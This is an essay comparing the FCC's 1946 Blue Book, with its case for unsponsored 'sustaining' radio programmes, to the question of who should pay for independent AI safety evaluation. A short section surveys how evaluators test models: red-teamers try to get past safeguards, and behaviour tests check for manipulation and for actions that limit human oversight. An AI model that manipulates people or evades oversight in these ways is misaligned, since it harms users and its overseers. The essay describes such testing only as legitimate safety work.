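# The FCC's Blue Book and Sustaining Programmes as a Model for Publicly Supported AI Safety Evaluation

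## What was a sustaining programme, and what is an independent safety evaluation?

The Blue Book is a report on American radio that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses broadcasters, published on 7 March 1946. Its formal title is *Public Service Responsibility of Broadcast Licensees*. The nickname comes from the light blue covers of the first copies, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' encyclopedia entry *Blue Book*. Advertisers paid for most of what Americans heard on the radio, and the FCC argued that advertisers would leave out programmes the public needed. It wanted stations to provide these as sustaining programmes, the trade's name for programmes that had no sponsor.

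A similar worry now applies to the testing of artificial intelligence. Developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, test their own models for danger and pay for some of the tests that outsiders run. If developers alone decide what to test, some tests that the public needs may never happen. The 1946 argument is one way to think about who should pay for those tests, though the analogy may fail. The comparison appears to be new, since a web search found no earlier published version, and there is no sign that the FCC's report shaped AI policy.

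### How American radio paid its way

Radio listeners paid only for a receiver, and advertisers covered the rest. *Advertisers and American Broadcasting* (2021) describes American broadcasting as unique among media industries in relying on sponsors and their advertising agencies for its content from the 1920s through the 1950s. A radio sponsor often supplied the show itself, while a newspaper advertiser only bought space next to the articles.

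The American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946), a pamphlet in its GI Roundtable series, describes how a sponsored programme reached listeners. A soap or tobacco company that wanted a national audience hired an advertising agency. The agency wrote the programme, found the performers and bought time through one of four national networks: the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), Mutual, or the American Broadcasting Company. The network then offered the programme to its affiliates, the local stations under contract to it. Networks owned few stations (NBC had six, CBS eight, Mutual none), so a programme reached a given town only if the station there agreed to carry it, a decision the trade called clearance. About 900 stations were on the air, and four in five belonged to a network or had a contract with one.

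According to the American Historical Association, 144 of the country's nearly three million businesses bought 97 percent of the national networks' airtime in 1943.

Networks and stations filled the remaining hours with their own sustaining programmes, including news bulletins, some symphony concerts and university round tables. They sometimes had commercial motives for doing so. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Sustaining Program* recounts that in the early 1930s William Paley, the president of CBS, gave affiliates the network's sustaining schedule free in exchange for an exclusive option on any part of their day for sponsored shows. NBC had been charging its affiliates for similar programmes.

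The government began regulating radio because nearby stations on the same frequency drown each other out. The American Historical Association notes that 732 stations were trying to use 90 channels in 1927, when Congress set up a Federal Radio Commission to regulate them. The FCC took over in 1934. Congress told it to grant or renew a licence only where doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience and necessity", and by 1945 a licence ran for three years. Applicants said how much time they would give to subjects such as education, religion and farming, and at renewal the FCC could compare those promises with what they had broadcast.

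The FCC mostly did not hold stations to their programming promises. Its chairman, Paul Porter, admitted to the broadcasters' trade association in March 1945 that the commission had renewed licences automatically even when stations fell far short of what they had promised, partly because it lacked staff. Station KIEV in Glendale, California, had promised a third of its time to educational and semi-educational programmes. FCC inspectors recorded its output on three days in December 1938, 36 hours in all, and found only 23 minutes that were neither records nor commercials. The FCC still renewed the licence, "with some reluctance".

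### Where the FCC drew the line

Every station kept a programme log, but stations disagreed on what the terms in it meant, so the FCC defined them. A commercial programme was one whose time a sponsor paid for, or one that spot announcements (short advertisements sold separately) interrupted at intervals of less than 15 minutes. A sustaining programme was one "neither paid for by a sponsor nor interrupted by a spot announcement". In July 1946 the FCC cut the interval to 14½ minutes, because most quarter-hour shows ran only that long. Read literally, neither definition covers an hour-long unsponsored concert with a single spot in the middle. Under the FCC's explanatory note, however, any interrupting spot makes a programme commercial.

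The second half of the commercial definition addresses how stations had been classifying programmes that contained spot announcements. In April 1944, the Baltimore station WBAL broadcast "Masters of Rhythm", a show of recorded music with six spot announcements, from 12:30 to 12:45 on weekdays. In "participating" shows like this, advertisers bought individual spots rather than the whole quarter-hour. A station that took "sponsored" to mean "somebody has paid for the programme" could therefore log such a show as sustaining, and the FCC found that some stations did so with shows containing three, four or even five spots. Without the new rule, the FCC warned, a 15-minute programme could contain five or more minutes of advertising and still count as sustaining.

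Some "bonus" stations used another loophole. They carried network shows without direct payment from the network and logged them all as sustaining, even those with sponsors' messages, arguing that they had received none of the money. Under the FCC's definition, a sponsored network show was commercial on every station that carried it, unless the station cut out every advertisement.

Loose labels make the statistics of the time hard to trust. In returns for January 1945, 703 stations classed 46.1 percent of their airtime as sustaining, a figure the FCC told readers to treat with caution. The same stations reported that commercial programmes filled 62.4 percent of the hours from 6 to 11 p.m., while the American Historical Association put the share at 80 to 90 percent of a typical evening. Station size probably explains part of that gap, since the 41 most powerful stations reported 84.7 percent.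 We don't know how much of the rest comes from stations understating their commercial time to look better.

The FCC wanted sustaining time to provide balance, cover subjects unsuited to sponsorship, serve minority tastes and non-profit groups, and allow experiment. But it defined a sustaining programme only by whether a sponsor paid for it and whether it was interrupted. The Sunday Philharmonic concerts began as sustaining programmes and later found a sponsor, so the same symphony could be logged as sustaining before the sponsorship and as commercial after it.

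### What a safety evaluation consists of

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. In practice, this covers several rather different activities.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the British government's AI Security Institute of its first year or so of testing, describes the main methods. In the cheapest, evaluators ask the model questions, for example on chemistry, and a second model grades the answers against an expert-written marking scheme. In a harder test, they give the model software tools and a target computer system with a hidden "flag", and it passes if it finds the flag. In a human uplift study, people attempt a task with the model's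 help, and researchers check whether they do better than people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute estimated that a round of automated tests takes a few days and the most thorough work with human experts takes several weeks. A low score on any of these tests is hard to interpret, because a more skilled user might get more out of the same model.

Evaluators also test a model's behaviour, meaning what it tends to do as opposed to what it could do. The AI Security Institute examines whether a model's advice is safe and how far the model can manipulate people's beliefs. It also studies whether models that act on their own over many steps might do so in ways that limit human oversight. In open-ended tests, a tester may give the model a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and watch how far it gets.

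Testers also pose as malicious users and try to get around a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with, for instance, a biological weapon.

In the last kind of evaluation, an outsider reviews a developer's safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use or release, without any contact with the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, gives the example of a claim that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The reviewer checks the steps from the test results to that claim for weaknesses, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. One limitation, which the Forum concedes, is that the documents describe how safeguards were designed to work, which may differ from how they work in use.

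How much any of this reveals depends on the evaluator's access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. They argue that this misses risks from how developers use models internally, and they recommend giving evaluators access like an employee's to systems, staff and documents.

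### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff do most of the evaluation of its models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and 68 percent of the evaluations were internal. Staff know the model best and have the fullest access to it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

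A developer can also hire a contractor to answer questions the developer chooses, typically because it lacks a specialist or needs more staff during a busy period. The Frontier Model Forum calls this supplementation and says it is meant less to evaluate the developer's safety claims than to add expertise or capacity.

An independent non-profit, such as a charity or a university group, chooses its own questions and methods and depends on outside funding. A government institute also chooses its own questions and methods, but it uses public funds and may have knowledge that no private body can get. The AI Security Institute, for example, cites its access to national security expertise. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which are the European Union and nine countries, including Australia,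 Kenya and the United States.

These four types overlap, and the term "third party" is especially ambiguous. A developer may pay an outside firm but let it choose its own methods, so the firm is independent in its methods but not in its funding. At the same 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sorted outside evaluation into red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by a network of recruited experts, assessments by specialists including government institutes, and independent research, some of which OpenAI funds.

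Adan and colleagues use a stricter definition. Independent evaluators must use their own judgement about methods and results, and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and funds. They must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and sustain the work over time. Taking part in an evaluation is not enough to qualify. In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenya's institute built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated material in Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the giver cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count free credits from a company as only partly under the evaluator's control.

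An independent evaluator here means a body outside the developer that chooses its own methods and does not depend on the developer for its income. The definition includes income because the comparison is with radio, where the main issue was who paid for programmes.

### The analogy, part by part

A station made or carried sustaining programmes for other people to enjoy, whereas an independent safety evaluation judges the developer itself.

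| American radio in 1946 | Nearest counterpart in AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, who paid for a show in order to sell goods | Developer, when it pays for tests of its own model | Both choose what to buy, but the show was not about the sponsor |
| Advertising agency, which wrote and produced the show | Contractor whom the developer hires | Close |
| Station, which held the licence and decided what to broadcast | Developer again, since it decides who gets inside access to the model | Partial |
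| Listener, who paid nothing for the programme | Users, governments and anyone a model might harm | Listeners heard the programme; the public may never see the results of a test |
| Sustaining time, which no sponsor had bought | Money, staff, computing and model access for a test that no developer has bought | A station could give airtime by itself; a test may need funds from one party and access from another |
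| Three-year licence | None in the United States | Scarce frequencies justified the licence, and AI models do not jam one another |

The developer appears twice in this table, as the company that pays for the tests and as the one that controls access to the model. In broadcasting, the sponsor and the station were usually separate businesses, and the FCC could press the station to resist the sponsor because the station needed its licence. When one company fills both roles, a regulator has no such intermediary to press.

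Sponsors and developers also have different motives. A soap company that declined to sponsor a symphony expected to sell more soap another way. A developer may have a reason to avoid a test, since a bad result could delay a release. A gap in evaluation could therefore come from reluctance, whereas the gap in radio came from indifference. But a developer also gains from learning that its model is dangerous before its customers do, and no sponsor gained anything comparable from a concert it had not paid for.

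None of the makers of sustaining programmes in the Blue Book does what an AI evaluator does. The inspectors who recorded KIEV come closer, as do the listener councils of Cleveland, Ohio, and Madison, Wisconsin, which the FCC held up as examples for other cities. The FCC hoped such groups would check which sustaining programmes their local stations had refused and what the stations had broadcast instead.

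## Why did the FCC think advertisers would leave gaps?

A radio sponsor bought a quarter-hour or a half-hour, cared about that slot, and had no reason to consider the day's programming as a whole. The FCC made this point central to its case in the longest part of the Blue Book, where it listed five jobs that sustaining programmes did and that sponsors would neglect if left to themselves.

Much of the testimony the FCC cited in support came from network executives. Frank Stanton of CBS, whom it quoted on three of the five jobs, had testified to a House committee in 1942. Niles Trammell, the president of NBC, had sworn an affidavit for the network's lawsuit against the FCC's network rules. Both men had an interest in making their unsponsored programmes sound generous. Their statements show that the industry accepted the principle, but they are weaker evidence of what listeners got.

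### Balance, and the soap operas

The first job of sustaining programmes was to balance the schedule. Stanton had explained that if sponsors bought mostly music, CBS would add drama or something similar in its sustaining hours. The FCC thought this kind of correction would always be necessary because advertisers, with some exceptions, preferred news and entertainment and would fill nearly all the airtime with them.

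The FCC did not require every station to be balanced by itself. In New York one station played mostly classical music and another mostly dance music, and a listener could find variety by turning the dial. The FCC also approved of "package" programmes, which a network or station produced itself and sold to a sponsor for a fixed slot, because they returned some control to the licensee. But it did not think they could do the other four jobs of sustaining programmes.

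The FCC's main example of lost balance was the soap opera, a daytime serial that made sense only to people who had heard the earlier episodes. In January 1940 soap operas filled 55 of the 59½ hours of sponsored daytime programmes that the four networks together carried each week. By April 1941 the networks were broadcasting about 50 sponsored soap operas a day. The number then fell somewhat, but in September 1945 NBC still had 19 every weekday and CBS had 17.

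The FCC cited a telephone survey of 32 large cities from the winter of 1944–45 in response to the suggestion that soap operas were simply what the daytime audience wanted. Among homes where somebody was in and awake to answer, the most popular soap opera reached 12.5 percent. The average soap opera reached 8.4 percent on NBC and 6.7 percent on CBS, and about 77 percent of those homes had the radio off.

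These figures are less damning than they look. People at home on a weekday may leave the radio off because they have work to do, and the FCC gave no figures for how a different kind of daytime programme would have fared. At 2.15 p.m. the NBC and CBS serials together reached 15 percent of the available homes. If about 23 percent of those homes had a set on, the average for soap-opera hours, well over half of the listening homes had chosen a serial. But the NBC and CBS stations in those cities were about four times as powerful as the other two networks' stations, so some listeners may have had little else that came in clearly.

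The stronger part of the argument concerns what sponsors were paying for. The FCC described two measures that advertisers used besides audience size. The "sponsor identification index" was the percentage of a programme's listeners who could name the sponsor or one of its products. The "product use index" compared use of the sponsor's brand among listeners and non-listeners.

The first measure can reverse a sponsor's ranking of two programmes. Suppose two-thirds of a soap opera's one million listeners remember the brand, or about 667,000 people, while only 30 percent of another programme's two million listeners do, or 600,000. A sponsor who is paying to be remembered will choose the soap opera, although the other programme reaches twice as many people. Soap operas were also cheap to produce, and five episodes reportedly cost less than some advertisers spent on a single one-minute recorded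 advertisement.

For the second measure, the FCC cited an actual soap opera whose listeners were more likely to use the sponsor's product (46.5 percent, compared with 25.1 percent of non-listeners). The FCC treated the difference as an effect of the programme, but people who already bought the brand may have been more likely to tune in. Either way, a sponsor who believed the figure would have kept the show. Duane Jones, the head of a large New York advertising agency, said that the best programme was "the one that sells the most goods", which might not be the one with the highest rating.

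The FCC admitted that these might not be the decisive reasons for the soap opera's success with advertisers, but the logic still holds. Listeners paid nothing for a programme, so the sponsor cared about their enjoyment only as far as it sold soap. A developer that pays for a safety evaluation can end up in a similar position, as can anyone who pays for something other people rely on.

### Four other jobs for unsponsored time

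The second job was to carry programmes that nobody ought to sponsor. Merlin Aylesworth, NBC's president, told a Senate committee in 1930 that his network would not sell college football, because he did not like the idea of hearing the Yale–Harvard game announced "through the courtesy of so and so". By 1941 Trammell's examples were religion, government information and political controversy instead. In 1945 the New York station WMCA refused to sell a programme that helped returning soldiers resettle, because veterans would resent a sponsor using their problems.

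This is the loosest of the five arguments. The FCC declined to list subjects unsuitable for sponsorship and left the matter to broadcasters and public feeling, which could change. Until 1945 the broadcasters' trade association's code kept controversial issues out of sponsored time, except in forums. In June 1945 the FCC held that a total ban on selling time for public issues might sometimes be against the public interest.

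The third job was to serve minority tastes. By this the FCC meant the unusual interests of small groups, but also the less common interests that most people have now and then, such as a comedy fan's wish for a weekly talk about books. Stanton said that CBS broadcast the New York Philharmonic and "Invitation to Learning", a discussion of literary classics, year after year although they never drew the largest audiences. Another CBS programme, "Of Men and Books", ran without a sponsor from May 1938 until one bought it in September 1945. The FCC welcomed such sales because each one freed sustaining time for something else that advertisers did not yet want to sponsor.

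Service to non-profit organisations came fourth, and the stations had made something like a bargain to provide it. In 1934 the Senate considered reserving a quarter of all broadcasting facilities for educational, religious, labour and similar groups. Congress asked the FCC to study the question instead, and in 1935 the FCC advised against any reservation because the commercial stations had testified that they would gladly give these groups time. Some of the resulting programmes were good. "The University of Chicago Round Table", which the university produced with NBC, won first prize for public discussion at an exhibition of educational radio in 1945.

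But stations could decline to take part. WBAL in Baltimore, an NBC affiliate, did not carry the "Round Table" in the week of April 1944 that the FCC examined, and ran recorded music and short commercial talks in its place. WBAL broadcast nearly ten hours of religious programmes that week, and religious organisations paid for all but 30 minutes.

The fifth job was experimentation. CBS used its own time and money to develop original radio drama in the "Columbia Workshop" and put correspondents on the air from around the world. The FCC doubted that sponsors, who feared giving offence, would have paid for such work. It quoted the president of the American Tobacco Company as saying that offending the public was the last thing he could afford. In what the FCC called an extreme example, Alexander Woollcott lost his "Town Crier" broadcasts in 1935 after his sponsor complained that he had criticised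 Hitler and Mussolini and might upset some listeners.

A few companies did much of the buying, so their caution mattered more. Four advertisers supplied 26 percent of CBS's business in 1944, and four agencies handled 38 percent of it. The soap maker Procter & Gamble bought about 2,000 hours of station time a week, equal to the full weekly airtime of 18 stations.

In all these cases the sponsor was indifferent or timid, but elsewhere in the Blue Book the FCC raised a case in which sponsors would have had a motive to keep a programme off the air. It asked how stations could make room for news that hurt large advertisers, such as government rulings against unfair advertising or doctors' reports on the effects of smoking. This is radio's closest parallel to a developer who would rather not see a test result. The FCC included the question in a list of 19 about public discussion and left all of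 them to the stations and to later cases.

### Good sponsored programmes, and the FCC's answer to them

The FCC called commercial programmes the most popular on the air and credited them with much of radio's success. When it began to question stations in 1945 about their low sustaining time, some replied that many of their commercial programmes clearly served the public. The FCC said it fully agreed.

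Broadcasters had always insisted that they were more than common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies that transmit whatever their customers send. The FCC argued that a station claiming this higher standing was responsible for its programmes and could not leave them to advertisers, however good the advertisers' programmes were. A few licensees had said they could not estimate their future sustaining time because they did not know how much time advertisers would want. The FCC thought these licensees had given up control of their stations. White's *The American Radio* (1947) similarly concluded that broadcasters themselves had to separate programming from selling goods.

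This is a reasonable argument about who should decide, but it does not show that listeners would hear anything better. A symphony sounds the same with or without a sponsor. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, even some of the Blue Book's sympathisers thought the FCC had overstated the contrast between sustaining and commercial programmes. The case for sustaining time is much stronger for programmes that no sponsor would have bought, but to make that case the FCC needed a reason to expect lasting gaps.

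### Steiner's model of programme choice

The economist Peter Steiner gave a more formal reason in 1952. Brenner sets out Steiner's assumptions in *Government Regulation of Radio Program Format Changes* (1978). Programmes come in distinct types, and a fixed number of people will listen to each type if a station offers it. Listening is free, and a programme costs the same to make and transmit however many people hear it. Every station in a single market tries to get as many listeners as it can in each period.

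Suppose 78 percent of a town's listeners want type A, 20 percent want type B, and 2 percent want something else. Stations that offer the same type split its audience equally. Each new station compares the audience it would get by joining the A stations with the audience it would get by being the first to offer B.

| Station | Share of listeners if it offers A | Share if it offers B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
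| First | 78% | 20% | A |
| Second | 39% | 20% | A |
| Third | 26% | 20% | A |
| Fourth | 19.5% | 20% | B |

With three stations on the air, all three offer A and get 26 percent each, while a fifth of the town has nothing it wants to hear. The second and third stations take all their listeners from the first. The fourth station is the first to do better by offering B instead of A, and it gains only half a percentage point. By the same arithmetic, no station would serve the last 2 percent until about the forty-eighth came on the air.

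A single owner of three stations, by contrast, gains nothing by competing with itself. It would put A on one station, B on the second and the remaining type on the third, and reach everyone. Steiner concluded that a monopoly would offer better variety than competition under certain conditions, one of which is that people refuse their second choice. If the B listeners would accept A, the owner could broadcast only A and save money.

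The result also depends on how lopsided tastes are. With a split of 60 to 40, the second station would get 30 percent by copying the first and 40 percent by offering B, so it would offer B and fill the gap. Steiner's argument therefore applies best where one taste dominates and stations are few, as they were in most American towns in 1946.

Steiner's argument also differs from the FCC's argument about soap operas. In Steiner's model, stations want the largest audience, whereas the FCC's argument is that a soap-opera sponsor turns down a larger audience for one that remembers the brand. The two arguments can both be true, of different sponsors, and they call for somewhat different remedies. More stations would eventually help the listeners whom Steiner's model leaves out, but would do less for people whom advertisers do not value.

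Other economists have doubted that stations simply copy one another. *A Public and Private-Choice Model of Broadcasting* (Noam, 1987) places television programmes on a scale from low to high culture and assumes that people will also watch programmes fairly close to their favourite. In this model, two commercial stations settle a little to either side of the middle, and each further station widens the range. The model also allows for advertisers who care about viewers' incomes. Noam assumed that richer people like high culture more, so these advertisers pull programmes towards it, which may help to explain why U.S. Rubber paid for the Philharmonic.

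Noam also warned supporters of public control that a government that ran the only channel and wanted to please as many viewers as possible would choose the same middling programmes as a commercial station. Two political parties competing for votes on the issue would do the same. He thought serving viewers with more demanding tastes usually took a semi-independent authority. On this account, replacing advertisers' money with public money is not enough to fill the gaps, because it also matters who chooses the programmes.

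The evidence from radio is mixed. The economist Joel Waldfogel reports that his earlier work with Steven Berry found too many radio stations entering the market, which fits Steiner's view that stations take listeners from one another. But Berry and Waldfogel treated all stations as equally different from each other, so they could not test whether stations were copying particular types of programme. Radio did become more specialised as the number of stations grew. Brenner counts 884 commercial AM stations in 1945, compared with 4,497 commercial AM and 2,873 commercial FM stations in 1977, by which time most offered one kind of programme for one kind of listener.

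Some services for minority tastes remained fragile even then. WEFM in Chicago had played classical music since 1940. Its owner reported an operating loss of almost $2 million over six years of selling advertising, and in 1972 a buyer proposed to switch the station to rock. Listeners fought the change in court, although it was never quite clear that they would have lost their only classical station. In 1976 the FCC announced that it would leave choices of format to the market. Brenner notes that the FCC also acknowledged that advertisers' choices do not directly reflect what listeners prefer.

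### How much sustaining time remained

The FCC suspected that sustaining programmes were disappearing from some stations, especially in the evening. It had no reliable series of figures to show a trend. What it had was the returns of 703 stations for January 1945, which gave these shares of airtime to sustaining programmes:

| Class of station | Number | All hours | 6 to 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
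| 50 kilowatts | 41 | 32.7% | 15.3% |
| 500 watts to 50 kilowatts | 214 | 38.7% | 27.1% |
| 250 watts or less | 376 | 52.4% | 46.1% |
| Part-time | 72 | 46.7% | 39.5% |
| All stations | 703 | 46.1% | 37.6% |

Sustaining programmes filled 46.1 percent of airtime overall, but they were scarcer at the hours when most people listened and on the stations that most people could hear. Between 6 and 11 p.m., 50-kilowatt stations gave them an average of 46 minutes. The overall average counts every station equally, so the 376 smallest dominate it, although each reached far fewer people than a 50-kilowatt station did. An average weighted by audience would almost certainly be lower.

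The FCC acknowledged that the data were poor. Besides using loose labels, some stations had filled in the forms carelessly, and some had reported more than five hours of programmes between 6 and 11 p.m. This last error shows in the published averages, which add up to five hours and two minutes for a 50-kilowatt station's evening. The loose labels mostly inflated sustaining time, so the true sustaining shares were probably lower.

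William Paley of CBS told a Senate committee in 1930 that sponsors paid for 22 percent of his network's hours and that the other 78 percent were sustaining. By January 1945, the 703 stations were reporting 53.9 percent of their time as commercial. This is the best available comparison for a trend, but one figure describes a network and the other describes stations. The size of the change is therefore uncertain, though it is hard to doubt that the commercial share rose.

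### What the affiliates refused

A network could produce a fine sustaining programme and still fail to reach most of the country, because each affiliate decided whether to clear it. The FCC collected figures for particular broadcasts in April and May 1944:

| Sustaining programme | Network | Stations that carried it | Stations that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Invitation to Learning" (literary classics) | CBS | 39 | 97 |
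| "Transatlantic Call" (made with the BBC) | CBS | 50 | 86 |
| "Columbia's Country Journal" (farming) | CBS | 53 | 83 |
| "Labor for Victory" (trade unions) | NBC | 35 | 104 |
| "Words at War" (plays from war books) | NBC | 52 | 61 |
| "Music of the New World" | NBC | 66 | 60 |
| "The Reviewing Stand" (current affairs) | Mutual | 40 | 176 |

NBC broadcast "Words at War" at 11.30 p.m. Eastern time and later dropped it, though the programme had won four citations from the Writers' War Board in eight months. The fourth network, then called the Blue Network, could not say which of its stations carried its sustaining programmes, and the FCC wondered how the network could decide which programmes to keep.

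The FCC said that a refusal did not prove bad faith. The affiliate might have had a more valuable local programme. The only way to find out was to look at what the station had broadcast instead, and the FCC did this for one week in February 1945 at WCAU in Philadelphia. WCAU was a 50-kilowatt station with a frequency to itself, and the group that controlled CBS also owned it, so it had as much reason as any affiliate to carry CBS's best unsponsored programmes.

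CBS offered WCAU 3,165 minutes of sustaining programmes that week, and WCAU broadcast 1,285 of them, or 40.6 percent. More than two-fifths of those 1,285 minutes aired after 11 p.m., and 55 minutes aired between 6 and 11 p.m. On Monday, Wednesday and Thursday, WCAU carried none of CBS's sustaining programmes between 9.45 a.m. and 11 p.m.

Most of the replacements the FCC listed had sponsors. On three evenings WCAU turned down singers with the Columbia Concert Orchestra and played records sponsored by a maker of cold remedies. It dropped "Invitation to Learning" for a restaurant company's "Children's Hour". On Sunday afternoons it carried the Philharmonic, which U.S. Rubber sponsored, but not a music critic's unsponsored five-minute introduction to the concert, because a taxi company had bought that time.

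The 55 minutes were 20.8 percent of the sustaining time that CBS offered WCAU between 6 and 11 p.m., so CBS must have offered only about four and a half hours out of a possible 35. The FCC blamed the networks for supplying so little in the best hours and the stations for refusing part of it.

Station owners said they had to drop the networks' sustaining programmes to fit in local ones, because sponsored network shows took up so much of the day. The FCC replied that its rules also let a station refuse the network's commercial programmes for two hours in every five. Its January 1945 figures are stronger evidence against the owners' claim. Between 6 and 11 p.m., the average station broadcast only 13 minutes of unsponsored programmes that came neither from a network nor from a recording, so stations were mostly not dropping sustaining programmes to make room for unsponsored local ones.

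One week at one station may not represent the industry. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, critics complained that the FCC had dwelt on a few bad stations in a well-meaning industry. The clearance figures are better evidence against this complaint than the WCAU example because they cover whole networks, though only for selected programmes on single days.

### Whether stations could afford more

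Sustaining time cost a station the money that a sponsor would have paid for it. The FCC therefore devoted a separate part of the Blue Book to the industry's finances, and concluded that they did not prevent a much broader service. Between 1937 and 1944 the revenue of all networks and stations rose from $114 million to $275 million, while profit before federal income tax rose from about $23 million to $90 million. The amount the industry spent on running its service fell from 83 cents of each dollar of revenue in 1938 to 67 cents in 1944.

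The FCC also found that by 1944 the industry's yearly profit was larger than the original price of all its buildings and equipment. This comparison exaggerates the industry's profitability because it leaves out licences, which were often a station's most valuable possession. To show who was really paying for radio, the FCC estimated that listeners spent 3.1 cents a day on each receiver, including electricity, repairs and the set itself, while advertisers spent 2 cents a day to reach it.

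In the same accounts, average spending on programmes rose 16 percent, from about $47,000 in 1938 to $54,000 in 1944, among stations that sold at least $25,000 of time a year, excluding the networks' main stations. Average profit more than tripled, from about $26,000 to $86,000. The 1944 group included many more stations, some of them probably small, which would hold both averages down.

But 1944 was an unusual year. The Museum of Broadcast Communications points out that newspapers had to limit advertising to save paper, and that tax rules encouraged companies with war contracts to advertise on radio to keep their names before the public. Some of the profit was likely to disappear when the war ended, so a duty that looked cheap in 1944 could become expensive. The same unusual demand for airtime may also have displaced sustaining programmes, in which case the January 1945 figures would overstate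 both the long-term problem and the industry's ability to solve it. Owners could also use the money for FM radio and television, which were about to arrive, and the FCC itself wanted broadcasters to be prosperous enough to attract the capital to build them.

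## Why did the sustaining requirement fail?

The FCC could already refuse to renew a station's licence, and the Blue Book proposed no new penalty. But the FCC lacked the evidence to justify a refusal, so it planned to have each station forecast its programmes, log them in a standard way and account for any difference between the forecast and the log when its licence came up for renewal.

### Logs, a sample week and a forecast

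The FCC's scheme sorted every programme into one of eight classes, based on whether it was commercial or sustaining and whether it came from a network, a recording, a news wire or live local performers. Stations would add up the hours in each class for three parts of the day: 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., 6 to 11 p.m., and the rest. The FCC divided the day because some stations had raised their sustaining percentages by crowding unsponsored programmes into the hours after 11 p.m. and before dawn.

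Compiling such figures for a whole year would have been a heavy accounting job, so the FCC designed a sample week. It would pick one random date for each day of the week, skipping holidays and spreading the dates across the year, from a Monday in the first two months to a Sunday in the last two. It would draw the dates only at the end of the year, so stations could not put on their best programmes for the sample. Stations could more easily prepare for a second check, which covered the week just before they applied for renewal.

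At renewal the FCC would compare the station's earlier forecast with the sample weeks. Network affiliates would also list the sustaining programmes they had turned down in a representative week and what they had broadcast instead. If the FCC was satisfied, it would renew the licence at once; otherwise it would hold a hearing.

The FCC did not say how much sustaining time was enough. It asked for "a reasonable proportion", reasonably spread over the day, and it would treat a station's forecast as "a responsible estimate rather than a binding pledge". A station could propose to specialise in one kind of programme if it showed that its community needed that more than a balanced service.

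### Promises that won licences

KIEV in Glendale was the FCC's first example of why it needed such a system. The station had promised a third of its time to educational and semi-educational matter, which would have been 12 of the 36 hours that inspectors recorded in 1938. Only 23 minutes of those 36 hours were neither records nor commercials, and according to the inspectors' daily notes, all 23 were announcements about lost and found pets. KIEV broadcast 721 commercial announcements in the same period, or about one every three minutes. The station said its policy was to allow no more than 160 in a ten-hour day, but its manager worked on commission.

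KIEV's promises had also led the Federal Radio Commission to halve the airtime of KGIX in Las Vegas in 1932, to make room for the service that Glendale was supposed to get. When the FCC reviewed KIEV's record in 1940, it found that the station had also given false figures for its spending on performers, and wrote that refusing renewal "might well be justified". It renewed the licence because KIEV had hired someone to arrange civic programmes, cut back on records and signed a five-year contract for news. The FCC warned that it would hold the old record against the station in any future case. By April 1944 KIEV was broadcasting news, but recorded music again filled more than 88 percent of its time, and live performers got about half an hour a day. The FCC published these figures in the Blue Book without reporting any action against the station.

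Other stations had won a frequency or longer hours partly by forecasting what they would broadcast, and then did not keep to the forecast. WSNY in Schenectady, New York, beat a rival applicant for its frequency partly by promising a detailed schedule with about 20 percent of its time given to recorded programmes. In a week of January 1945 they took up 78 percent, although the FCC thought the station was making a genuine effort to serve the town. WTOL in Toledo, Ohio, asked to broadcast in the evenings so that local groups could be heard, and said that 84 percent of its time after 6 p.m. would be live. It joined a national network eight months after getting permission. In one week of November 1944, its only live, local and unsponsored programmes after 6 p.m. were ten minutes of bowling scores and ten minutes of sports news.

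In these cases, applicants gained by promising more and faced no penalty for breaking their promises. If WSNY had honestly forecast that 78 percent of its programming would be recordings, it might well have lost to its rival. With better logs, the FCC would have found the gap between promised and actual programming sooner, but it had known about KIEV's gap since 1938.

### What gave the FCC a say in programmes

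The legal case for the scheme began with the shortage of frequencies. *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, by the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters, describes how educators, trade unionists, churches and politicians in the 1920s feared that commercial stations would shut them out. They wanted a law obliging stations to sell time to anyone, while the stations wanted full control of what they broadcast. Congress compromised in 1927 and again in 1934, letting licensees turn anyone away but requiring them to serve the public interest. On this view a licensee is a public trustee that has exclusive use of a frequency and owes something to the people the law keeps off it.

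The same law forbade the FCC to censor, but the courts rejected the argument that this ruled out any interest in programmes. In 1931 a federal appeals court held that, because frequencies were limited, the regulator had to consider the quality of a station's service when renewing its licence. The broadcasters' own trade association told Congress in 1934 that the regulator had a "manifest duty" to check that stations gave adequate service, including a considerable proportion of programmes on education, religion, labour and farming.

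In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's rules on contracts between networks and affiliates. The Court reasoned that the FCC had to consider more than engineering, because otherwise it could not choose between two applicants with equally good equipment and finances. The dissent, reprinted in Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting*, argued that if the networks' contracts needed correcting, the FCC should have asked Congress for the power instead of inventing it. In *Red Lion* (1969), the Court went further and held that the government could require a licensee to share its frequency and act as a "proxy or fiduciary" for its community.

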